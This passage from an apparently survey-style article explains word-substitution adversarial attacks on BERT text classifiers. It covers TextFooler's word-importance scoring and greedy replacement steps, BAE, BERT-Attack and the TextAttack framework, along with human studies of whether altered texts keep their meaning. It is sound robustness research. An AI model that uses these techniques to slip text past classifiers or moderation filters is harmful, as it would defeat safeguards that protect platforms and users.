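The third penalty preserves most of the information that the vectors had captured from ordinary text. With 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms, the adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". "Afford" is a verb, so an attacker who wants grammatical sentences needs a further filter. The neighbours of "British" included "London" and "BBC", which are not synonyms of it. Every word still had a single vector, regardless of its meaning in a particular sentence.

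### TextFooler, step by step

Jin and colleagues used the same tuned embeddings in TextFooler, the best-known attack of this period. It keeps one version of the text instead of 60 and works through the words in order of importance.

To measure the importance of a word w, the program deletes it and submits the shortened text to the classifier. Let Y be the correct label, F_Y(X) the probability that the classifier gives to Y for the text X, and X∖w the text without w. If the classifier still outputs Y, the score is the fall in that probability:

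I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to Z, the score also includes the rise in the probability of Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

Suppose a two-label classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95. Deleting one word lowers this to 0.60, so that word scores 0.35. Deleting a different word instead lowers it from 0.95 to 0.40, which flips the label. When the label flips, the score adds the correct label's drop to the wrong label's rise. The wrong label rises from 0.05 to 0.60, so this word scores 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10.

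With two labels, the probabilities add up to one, so a flip always doubles the score. If the correct label starts at 0.95, a deletion that lowers it to 0.51 scores 0.44, but one that lowers it to 0.49 jumps to 0.92. Words whose deletion flips the label therefore tend to rank highest.

TextFooler removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list. It then takes the most important remaining word and looks for a replacement:

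1. It collects up to 50 of the nearest words in the tuned embeddings, all with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
2. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares sentences with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector. Candidates below a similarity threshold drop out.
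4. It runs the classifier on the rest. If any candidate flips the label, the program picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability the most and moves on to the next word.

The search is greedy, so it never reconsiders an earlier replacement. Step 3 is ambiguous because Jin and colleagues describe a comparison with the original text, but their pseudocode compares each candidate with the text as altered so far. In the pseudocode version, several small changes could each pass the filter and add up to a large one.

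"Is BERT Really Robust?", the paper that introduced TextFooler, includes an attack on the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the predicted label changed from negative to positive. The classifier in this example was an LSTM, not BERT.

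### What TextFooler did to BERT

The results for BERT come from samples of 1,000 test texts per dataset. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, and the last dataset contains news articles that the classifier has to label real or fake.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before attack | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
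| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

(The running text of the paper gives slightly different figures for Yelp, a fall from 95.6% to 6.8%.)

BERT was only slightly more robust than the older networks. On IMDB, the attack reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 0.3% and a convolutional network's to zero. It changed the smallest share of words on the long IMDB reviews, 6.1% or about 13 words, and the largest on AG News, more than one word in five. On the fake news dataset, Jin and colleagues found that it was easy to pass real articles off as fake but much harder to pass fake articles off as real.

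The sentence similarity filter weakened the attack only slightly. BERT's accuracy on MR fell to 11.5% with the filter and would have fallen to 6.2% without it. The filter also removed some absurd replacements. In a review that praised computer-animated faces as "very expressive", the attack changed the phrase to "very affective" with the filter and "very diction" without it.

To test whether the ranking of words mattered, Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in the same way but chose them at random. BERT's accuracy was still 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG News. So most synonym swaps do not change BERT's prediction, and TextFooler works because it finds the few words that the label depends on.

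But this control fixed the number of changes. Yoo and colleagues let a random-order attack continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. On MR, it succeeded against BERT about as often as an attack that ranked words by the effect of deleting them (17.6% and 17.0%). Both attacks were under much stricter constraints than TextFooler's. The random-order attack used 12 queries per sentence instead of 29 because it didn't need any for ranking. Ranking seems to matter most when the attacker can change only a few words.

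The altered IMDB reviews transferred poorly between models. Of the reviews that TextFooler had rewritten to fool BERT, the LSTM labelled 85.1% correctly and the convolutional network 84.1%. Both had scored between 89% and 90% on the original reviews. BERT correctly labelled 87.9% of the reviews that had fooled the LSTM. Transfer was stronger in natural language inference, where two other models correctly labelled only 54.6% and 58.2% of the examples altered to fool BERT.

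An attacker who wants to fool a particular review classifier therefore usually has to query it, and queries cost money. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, estimated that an attack with 1,000 queries would cost $0.50 to $1 per adversarial example on Google's text analysis service, and added that a burst of so many queries might make the operator suspicious. Their method reduces the number of queries by learning from earlier attempts. A simple statistical model predicts which words are worth attacking, and the direction of a successful replacement in the embedding space guides the choice of the next one. On IMDB, this cut the queries of a TextFooler-style attack on BERT from 1,134 to 404 per review and left after-attack accuracy almost unchanged at 13.4%. For a variant of the genetic attack, the number of queries fell from 6,493 to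 212.

### The original human ratings

Jin and colleagues asked people to judge 100 altered sentences from MR and 100 from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset that uses image captions. Two native English speakers completed each task.

- Grammar, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 4.22 for the original MR sentences and 4.01 for the altered ones. On SNLI the averages were 4.50 and 4.27.
- The judges gave the altered text the same label as the original in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI.
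- For similarity of meaning, the judges chose between "similar" (1 point), "ambiguous" (0.5) and "dissimilar" (0). The averages were 0.91 and 0.86.

These ratings supported the claim that TextFooler's output kept the original meaning, which later re-evaluations disputed. They are also limited evidence about BERT. The MR sentences in the study had fooled the LSTM, and the attack had to change more words to fool BERT than to fool the LSTM. Only the SNLI sentences came from attacks on BERT, and the judges' label changed in 15% of those cases.

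Jin and colleagues described three kinds of error in their own word substitutions. First, the embeddings don't distinguish between a word's senses, so "shows" became "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money. Second, replacing a word that can be two parts of speech can break the grammar, as when "is biking" became "is motorcycle". Third, a substitution that is harmless in one task can change the correct answer in another. Replacing "kid" with "girl" doesn't make a film review more or less favourable, but in natural language inference it may mean that the first sentence no longer implies the second.

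### BERT proposes its own substitutes

In 2020 two groups tried to avoid synonyms with the wrong sense by using BERT to suggest replacements. BERT was pretrained to predict hidden words from their context, so it could suggest words that fit the sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor". A table of synonyms might offer "broke" for "poor" because it ignores context, while a model that uses the whole sentence is more likely to offer "terrible".

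BAE ranks words by deletion, much as TextFooler does. It then hides the chosen word and takes the 50 most likely replacements from a pretrained BERT not fine-tuned for the task. A replacement can fit perfectly and mean the opposite. In "the food was good", BERT may well suggest "bad" for "good". BAE therefore filters out antonyms in sentiment tasks and requires the same part of speech and a sentence similarity of at least 0.8. It can also insert a new word before or after an existing one.

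When BAE only replaced words, it was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of the seven datasets, although Garg and Ramakrishnan write that TextFooler was "sometimes" stronger. On MR, BAE's replacements reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1%, while TextFooler reduced it to 30.7%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that words proposed by BERT have little effect on a classifier fine-tuned from the same model. Against the LSTM and the convolutional network, BAE's replacements usually reduced accuracy more than TextFooler's.

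Insertions made BAE more effective. When the attack could replace a word and then insert another beside it, BERT's accuracy on MR fell to 19.2%. An insertion keeps every word of the original, as in "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which BERT rated negative.

People found BAE's sentences more natural than TextFooler's. On one dataset, three annotators gave original texts an average of 4.26 out of 5, BAE's replacements 3.91 and TextFooler's 3.17. Across three datasets, they recognised the original sentiment in about 84% to 85% of BAE's texts, compared with 79% to 83% for TextFooler and 90% to 96% for the originals. Adding insertions to the replacements raised the automatic similarity score but made it harder for people to recognise the sentiment. Garg and Ramakrishnan took this as a warning about relying on such scores. Their evidence on reviews is more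 limited than the dataset names suggest, because the Amazon, Yelp and IMDB test sets had only 100 texts each, with average lengths between 10 and 18 words.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead leaves the word to be replaced in the text. If the program hides "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" is as good a guess as any, but BERT's suggestions stay closer to the original meaning if "cat" remains. This also saves time, because one run of BERT on the original text yields candidates for every position.

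Words that BERT splits into pieces need an extra step, because BERT proposes candidates for each piece separately. A word with two pieces and 48 candidates for each has 48² = 2,304 possible replacements. BERT-Attack scores these combinations with the language model and keeps the most plausible ones. When Li and colleagues skipped such words, BERT's after-attack accuracy on Yelp rose from 5.1% to 7.1%, so including them makes the attack slightly stronger.

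The attack ranks words by hiding each one in turn, where TextFooler deletes it. It removes stop words, and antonyms in sentiment tasks, but doesn't check parts of speech. Li and colleagues compared it with the two earlier attacks on fine-tuned BERT classifiers. These are the results for IMDB, where BERT's accuracy before the attack was 90.9%:

| Attack | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries per review | Seconds per review |
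|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 | 2,582 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 42.4 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 16.0 |

The accuracy figure for the genetic attack is less certain because it comes from only 50 reviews. On Yelp, BERT-Attack reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% with 273 queries, changing 4.1% of the words, or about six in an average review. TextFooler had to change about three times as many words for a similar result.

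One IMDB review asks why a television adaptation altered so many facts, and whether this was to make the "story" more horrible. Replacing "story" with "plot" changed BERT's label from negative to positive. In another review, replacing "highly recommend" with "inordinately recommend" changed the label from positive to negative. Li and colleagues concluded that, unlike human readers, BERT classifies a long review based on a few words.

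Li and colleagues also asked three annotators to label 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets, and used the majority answer. On IMDB, people correctly labeled 91% of the original reviews and 85% of the altered ones. On MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset with more varied texts, their accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the words that the two sentences in a pair often share, because replacing one of these words in only one sentence makes the relation harder to judge. But if people no longer give the original answer, the attack may have changed the correct answer. The researchers also acknowledge that BERT sometimes suggests antonyms or irrelevant words, despite the filter.

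### Four interchangeable parts

By 2020 the literature contained well over a dozen attacks, each with its own code, test samples and target models, which made their results hard to compare. When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, they reported a 99.7% success rate against an LSTM on IMDB, with 5.1% of the words changed, and compared this with the 97.0% and 14.7% that Alzantot and colleagues had published for their genetic attack. But TextFooler tried up to 50 substitutes per word, while the genetic attack tried eight. The two attacks also filtered their texts differently, TextFooler by sentence similarity and the genetic attack with a language model. Yoo and colleagues objected that nobody could tell from this comparison which attack had the better search method.

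*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) introduced a library that builds every attack from four parts: a goal function, constraints, a transformation (the permitted edits) and a search method. Roth and colleagues later adopted these four parts for their survey.

For the attacks described so far, the goal is usually the same, any wrong label. The other three parts differ as follows:

| Attack | Transformation | Main constraints | Search method |
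|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (words) | Word swap suggested by the gradient | Embedding similarity, part of speech, number of words changed | Beam search |
| DeepWordBug | Letter edits | Number of letter edits | Greedy, by word importance |
| Genetic attack | Neighbour in tuned embeddings | Embedding distance, language model, share of words changed | Genetic algorithm |
| TextFooler | Neighbour in tuned embeddings | Embedding distance, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
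| BAE | Word proposed by BERT | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
| BERT-Attack | Word proposed by BERT, including pieces | Sentence similarity, share of words changed | Greedy, by word importance |

TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack share a search method but differ in where they get replacement words and how strictly they filter them. A researcher can replace one part of an attack without changing the rest. For example, changing TextFooler's goal function can turn it into an attack on translation systems that tries to change every word of the output.

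The library contained 16 attacks at release, and Morris and colleagues checked five of them against published results. TextFooler was about as strong as reported, with a success rate of 88.7% against a BERT classifier on MR, compared with 86.7% in the original paper. The genetic attack's success rate against an LSTM on IMDB was 73%, down from the published 97%. Morris and colleagues had expected a drop because they used a later, faster version of the attack with stricter rules about which words fit the context. In one of the library's examples, BERT was 99% confident that "Perfect performance by the actor" was positive and 100% confident that "Spotless performance by the actor" was negative.

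The choice of constraints can matter more than the search method. In tests by Yoo and colleagues, greedy search with deletion ranking succeeded against BERT on 33.7% of Yelp reviews when it drew substitutes from the tuned embeddings under strict filters. With synonyms from HowNet, a lexical database, and no limit on embedding distance, the same search succeeded on 91.9%. Under the strict filters, a genetic algorithm raised the success rate only to 37.6% and took 5,098 queries per review instead of 189.

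The settings in the library's versions of BAE and BERT-Attack also differ widely. BAE must keep a similarity of about 0.94 within a 15-word window around the change, while BERT-Attack needs only 0.2 over the whole text. TextAttack's current documentation, which lists 24 attacks from the literature, advises against comparing them with their default settings, since a higher success rate may only reflect looser constraints.

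Researchers still use these attacks as standard tests. *WADBERT* (2026), a paper about detecting attacks on websites, tested its detector against TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and two other attacks, and TextFooler had the lowest success rate. Researchers have also returned to the genetic algorithm. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) built a new version inside TextAttack that uses the four words on either side of a word to choose its replacement. In their best case, it cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%. But it changed almost twice as many words as BAE and did not constrain part of speech or similarity of meaning.

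## Did the altered texts keep their meaning? (2020 to 2025)

TextFooler attacked a film review that read, "Jagger, Stoppard and director Michael Apted deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride." It replaced "riveting" with "baffling", "romantic" with "sappy" and "ride" with "motorbike". The attack counted as a success because BERT's label changed from positive to negative, but most readers would probably call the new sentence negative too. In that case, BERT classified the new sentence correctly, and its answer was scored as wrong because it was compared with the original sentence's label.

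If the altered texts often lose their original meaning, a success rate of 85% or 90% mostly measures how far the attack has rewritten them. The researchers who built the attacks had asked small groups of people whether the texts kept their meaning, and the answers were mostly reassuring. From 2020, other researchers asked more people, often with different questions, and got less reassuring answers.

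### Four conditions that an altered text can break

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), from the group behind TextAttack, published the motorbike example in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They proposed four kinds of constraint and showed how each could be broken by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- Semantics: the text must keep its meaning. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" does not.
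- Grammar: the change must not add errors, as "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" does.
- Overlap: the characters must stay close to the original. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" changes too many of them.
- Non-suspicion: a reader should not suspect that anyone has altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning, but Shakespeare never used "gonna".

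An attacker may not need all four. A student who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar. Someone who distributes pirated PDFs can leave visible changes, because the readers know what they are getting and don't mind. (Whether attackers usually need to hide their changes became a dispute of its own.)

Keeping a text's meaning also differs from keeping its correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. The opposite is more common with film reviews, since a review can change its meaning and stay just as hostile. Some later studies counted changed meanings and others counted changed labels, which explains much of the difference between their results.

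### "Similar" or "the same meaning"?

Morris and colleagues collected successful attacks by TextFooler on BERT and by the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues on an LSTM. They drew 100 examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and showed each one to ten crowdworkers. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 ("agree") for meaning to count as preserved. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

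Jin and colleagues had asked two judges whether TextFooler's altered film review sentences were similar to the originals, and the judges gave them 0.91 out of 1. But two sentences that share 17 of their 20 words are similar in an obvious sense, even if one of the other three words reverses the meaning. This more lenient question was also easier to ask, because the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk offered a ready-made questionnaire with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". The wording may not explain the whole gap between the two studies, because they also used different judges and partly different target models.

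The layout of the question also matters. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, suspect that workers who compare two long documents don't check the details, and they argue that a survey should point out the changed passages. Two of them, Meng and Wattenhofer, had run a more lenient survey for *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020). They asked workers to label 100 altered texts per dataset and judge their similarity to the originals. On IMDB, the workers' accuracy was only 2% lower on the altered reviews. Meng and Wattenhofer concluded that their attack mostly preserved content and sentiment, though the workers' labeling accuracy is evidence only about sentiment.

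Asking people whether a change preserves meaning can produce unreliable answers. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning of a sentence. The workers may have been judging whether both words fitted the sentence, not whether they meant the same thing. Hauser and colleagues added a note explaining the difference, and rejected work from people who gave strange answers on test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch".

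Morris and colleagues also checked grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were mistakes that people seldom make, such as a plural word after "a" or "an", which rose from 20 cases to 294 across 3,115 examples. To measure suspicion, the researchers showed workers an even mix of original film review sentences and TextFooler's versions and asked which ones a computer had altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They suspected 57% of the altered sentences and 19% of the originals.

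### What stricter filters did to the success rate

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which uses the same search method as TextFooler but with tighter constraints. They asked people whether swapping one word for another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the two words' embeddings. The TextFooler settings they started from required only 0.5 (Jin and colleagues give 0.7 in their paper). For whole sentences, they generated examples at five thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99, had people rate them, and chose 0.98. They also rejected any altered text in which LanguageTool found new errors.

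The table compares the two attacks on BERT. People rated the meaning only for the three review datasets.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
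| MultiNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the drop in success rate came from the rule about single words. Removing that rule raised TFAdjusted's success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence rule instead raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

The same experiment showed that TextFooler's published success rate was higher than the genetic attack's because its constraints were looser, not because its search was better. With TextFooler's constraints for both, the genetic algorithm succeeded against BERT on 95.0% of MR sentences and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. With TFAdjusted's constraints, the genetic algorithm was still ahead, by 12.0% to 10.6%, although a gap that small could be chance. The greedy search needed far fewer queries, however. Under TextFooler's constraints, it used 77 per sentence, compared with 3,226 for the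 genetic algorithm.

Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler also succeeds partly because its code, like Jin and colleagues' pseudocode, compares each candidate only with the latest altered version of the text. When Hauser and colleagues kept the thresholds but compared every candidate with the original, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

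They also thought TFAdjusted's thresholds were too strict, because their own workers had accepted some substitutions with lower scores. A filter that also rejects acceptable substitutions makes the classifier look more robust than it is, so TFAdjusted's 5% to 15% probably underestimates how often a valid attack exists.

### From single words to "96% to 99%"

Hauser and colleagues gave the harshest estimate in the dispute, concluding that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. They studied four attack methods, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS, against BERT classifiers for AG News and short Yelp reviews. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, a database that lists synonyms for each sense of a word, and applies no further filter.

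Hauser and colleagues tested 100 substitutions from each attack. Ten workers saw each substitution in a fragment of about 11 words, not the whole text, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it preserved the fragment's meaning. The study counted a substitution as valid if its average rating reached about 5, "somewhat agree". By that standard, 24% of TextFooler's substitutions were valid, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. BAE scored lowest even though its threshold for sentence similarity was the highest of the four.

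They then defined a valid attack as one in which every substitution is valid. If a share q of all substitutions is valid, and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, they estimated the share of valid attacks as

p(1)·q + p(2)·q² + p(3)·q³ + …

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% with two changed words and 1.4% with three. On AG News, TextFooler changes about nine words in an average story, so nearly all of the sum comes from the few attacks that change only one or two. The sum is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

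The substitutions in a text are not independent of each other, although raising q to a power assumes they are. Some texts may be full of words with good synonyms, and others may have none. Suppose that every attack changes three words and that 24% of all substitutions are valid. All three substitutions are then valid in 1.4% of the texts if the valid ones are scattered at random, but in 24% if they all fall in the same texts. Such clustering could make the true share several times higher than the estimate.

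Hauser and colleagues admit that the assumption is false but argue that the estimate is, if anything, too generous to the attacks. Three of the four attacks choose their last substitution for its similarity to the original, so the earlier substitutions are worse than the average suggests. And a reader who accepts each change on its own may still reject a text that contains several. Both points are reasonable, but they don't rule out clustering, and only ratings of whole texts could have settled the question. Even in the fully clustered example, three-quarters of the attacks fail the test, so the finding that most attacks fail is much better supported than the 96% figure.

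The test is also strict, because a single substitution that changes the meaning disqualifies an attack, even if it doesn't affect the correct label. The 96% to 99% figure therefore doesn't measure how often BERT's new answer was right.

### Why the automatic checks missed so much

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause in the attacks themselves, starting with PWWS. It should have the best substitutes because it takes them from WordNet, which is made by hand. But PWWS pools the synonyms for all of a word's senses. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, so "commend" would fit, but WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate" for its other sense, to push for something. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 PWWS substitutions in AG News stories. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense,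 and 75.4% belonged to another sense of the word.

The other sources of candidates looked even worse. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word in the tuned embeddings that TextFooler uses, an average of 0.22 were WordNet synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in another sense. About 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. When BERT filled in a hidden word, its top 30 suggestions contained, on average, 0.08 synonyms in the right sense. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because a program assigned each word's sense, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people about the substitutes that WordNet doesn't list, some of which may be harmless in a news story.

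An attack can start from poor candidates and still produce good texts if its filters work, so Chiang and Lee tested the filters too.

Similarity between the tuned word embeddings was good at excluding antonyms, as intended, but poor at telling the right sense of a word from the wrong one. It also scored other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", higher than true synonyms.

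Chiang and Lee found that the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler and BAE use to measure sentence similarity, gave nearly the same scores whether words were replaced with synonyms or antonyms. Even after up to ten words were replaced with random common words, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, while attacks often set their minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower. Encoders of this kind produce similar vectors for any two sentences that share most of their words, and people show the same weakness when a survey asks them about similarity.

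The grammar checker, LanguageTool, missed most wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 correct AG News texts and put an average of 4.37 verbs in each into the wrong form, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors. This weakens one of the claims for TFAdjusted, whose examples contain no new errors that LanguageTool can find. TFAdjusted's high similarity threshold favours changes of word form, and Chiang and Lee found that many of its changes were ungrammatical changes of word form.

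### Changed meanings, unchanged labels

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the largest of these surveys, in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They asked 378 people about more than 3,000 reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes (the source of MR), some original and some altered by one of nine word-level attacks. No text was longer than 50 words. In the main part of the questionnaire, each participant saw five altered texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time, and labelled each as positive or negative.

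Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues stress the 28.1% disagreement on altered texts, but the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of it. Results varied widely by attack. For four of the nine attacks, including TextFooler, participants' accuracy on the altered texts was not significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For BAE it was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

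In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) compared algorithms with people as attackers. If algorithms fail because they don't understand the text, people should produce better examples. 43 crowdworkers tried to fool a RoBERTa classifier on 170 IMDB reviews. They could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they had to preserve the meaning and the grammar. A web page highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's prediction and showed the new prediction after each attempt. Participants had to make at least 15 attempts per review.

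The human participants fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the reviews, compared with 86% in an earlier practice task that let them ignore meaning and grammar. Mozes and colleagues asked other people to rate the sentiment of the altered reviews. Only 58% of the successful human examples had kept their original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. The participants needed far fewer queries, an average of 10.9 per successful example that kept its sentiment, against 515 for TextFooler. For most pairs of attackers, human or machine, the successful examples did not differ significantly in how natural readers found them.

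It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the task and how much to the participants. Researchers with experience in language processing succeeded even less often than the crowdworkers, which suggests that the task itself is difficult when they can only replace single words and must keep the text's meaning. Mozes and colleagues suggested that attacks on whole phrases might work better.

The next table sets these results beside the ratings of single substitutions. Both studies of labels used a faster version of the genetic attack.

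| Attack | Substitutions that kept the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered texts that people labelled correctly (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Successful examples that kept their sentiment (Mozes and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 93% |
| Genetic attack | – | 84.2% | 86% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | – |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | – |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 82% |

Three in four of TextFooler's substitutions failed to preserve the meaning of the words around them, yet readers gave the altered text its original label about nine times in ten. An example from Mozes and colleagues suggests how both can be true. A reviewer wonders how big stars could appear in one of the "dullest" movies ever. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which reversed the meaning of the sentence and changed RoBERTa's label to positive. Readers still rated the altered review 1.0 on a scale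 where 1 is very negative, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative.

In such a case the classifier has made a real mistake. The figures in the last column may look somewhat better than they should, because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts with exactly neutral ratings. They also apply only to sentiment, which a long review expresses many times. Substitutions do more damage in natural language inference, where one word can determine the answer. Li and colleagues' annotators had already found this with BERT-Attack.

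### How suspicious the texts looked

Participants in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. When told how many words had changed, they identified 52.4% of the changed words. Texts looked more suspicious when an attack had changed more words, but the number of changes had no clear effect on whether people labeled the texts correctly.

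Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, used a five-point scale, which separates slight doubt from firm conviction as a yes-or-no question cannot. A rating of 1 meant the reader was very confident that a person wrote the text and no computer altered it, and 5 meant the reader was very confident that a computer altered it. They collected 3,715 ratings of film review sentences, some original and some altered by TextFooler, the genetic attack, BAE or an attack that makes typing errors.

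The original sentences averaged 2.05 and the altered ones 2.42. TextFooler (2.24) and the genetic attack (2.23) scored close to the originals, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. BAE scored worst, at 2.68, though Garg and Ramakrishnan's three annotators had found its sentences more natural than TextFooler's. Three workers rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same grade to only 43.

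The share of "suspicious" texts depends heavily on which grades count as suspicious. People suspected 27% of the altered sentences if only grades 4 and 5 count, and 71% if every grade above 1 does. Tonni and colleagues note that the 71% is closer to the earlier survey's 60.3%. But by that second rule, people also suspected 61% of the originals, nearly three times the earlier survey's 21.4%, so the two surveys agree less than the figures for altered texts suggest. In both surveys, people found the altered texts more suspicious than the originals, but the gap was much smaller on the graded scale.

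The grades barely correlated with the usual automatic measures of similarity between the original and altered texts, so filtering for similarity does little to make a text look natural. Tonni and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the grades (its predictions correlated with them at 0.52) and added it to TextFooler as another constraint. In a small test on 23 sentences that the model had rated as especially suspicious, people preferred the new version for 18 and the ordinary TextFooler version for 5.

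### The examples that survived

BERT remained vulnerable to synonym attacks even in the critics' own tests. TFAdjusted fooled it on 5% to 15% of texts, with changes that people on average accepted or very nearly accepted. In one case, BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films". When Hauser and colleagues raised TextFooler's thresholds to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, the attack still succeeded on 7.5% of AG News texts and 11.1% of Yelp texts. They wrote that an attack with a 10% to 20% success rate and valid examples would be worth much more than one that reached 80% to 90% with nonsensical words.

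In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) set out to collect valid examples on a large scale. They built AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. They used 14 methods, including typing errors, synonyms, paraphrases and distracting additions such as random web addresses. For the automatic attacks, they generated examples against BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models, and kept only those that fooled all three. They discarded word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. Five people then labelled each remaining example, and it stayed in the dataset only if at least four agreed on the original label.

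About 90% of the examples failed, a far worse result than Dyrmishi and colleagues found. How the examples were selected may partly explain this. When an attack has really changed the correct answer, all three models are likely to change theirs, so keeping only the examples that fool all three favours invalid ones. The four-out-of-five rule excludes ambiguous texts as well as those with a new meaning, and some of the tasks are harder to judge than sentiment.

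The finished test set has 4,978 examples, of which 747 were written by people or generated from templates that people wrote. Another 933 came from typing errors, 431 from TextFooler and 324 from BERT-Attack. Wang and colleagues then tested models that had not been used to select the examples. ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, averaged 93.2% on the ordinary GLUE tasks and 41.7% on AdvGLUE. Because every automatically generated example had already fooled three models, that score doesn't measure how common such texts are. But people had agreed on the right answer to each example, and ELECTRA still got most of them wrong even though the attacks had never targeted it. Later researchers used the same test set to evaluate much larger models.

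## Adversarial training and detection (2019 to 2026)

Even under strict filters, some synonym attacks fooled BERT with texts that kept their meaning, so people running classifiers had reason to defend them. One defense is to train the classifier on attacked texts. Another is to leave the classifier unchanged and either check each incoming text for tampering or undo the tampering before classification.

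### Training against the worst case

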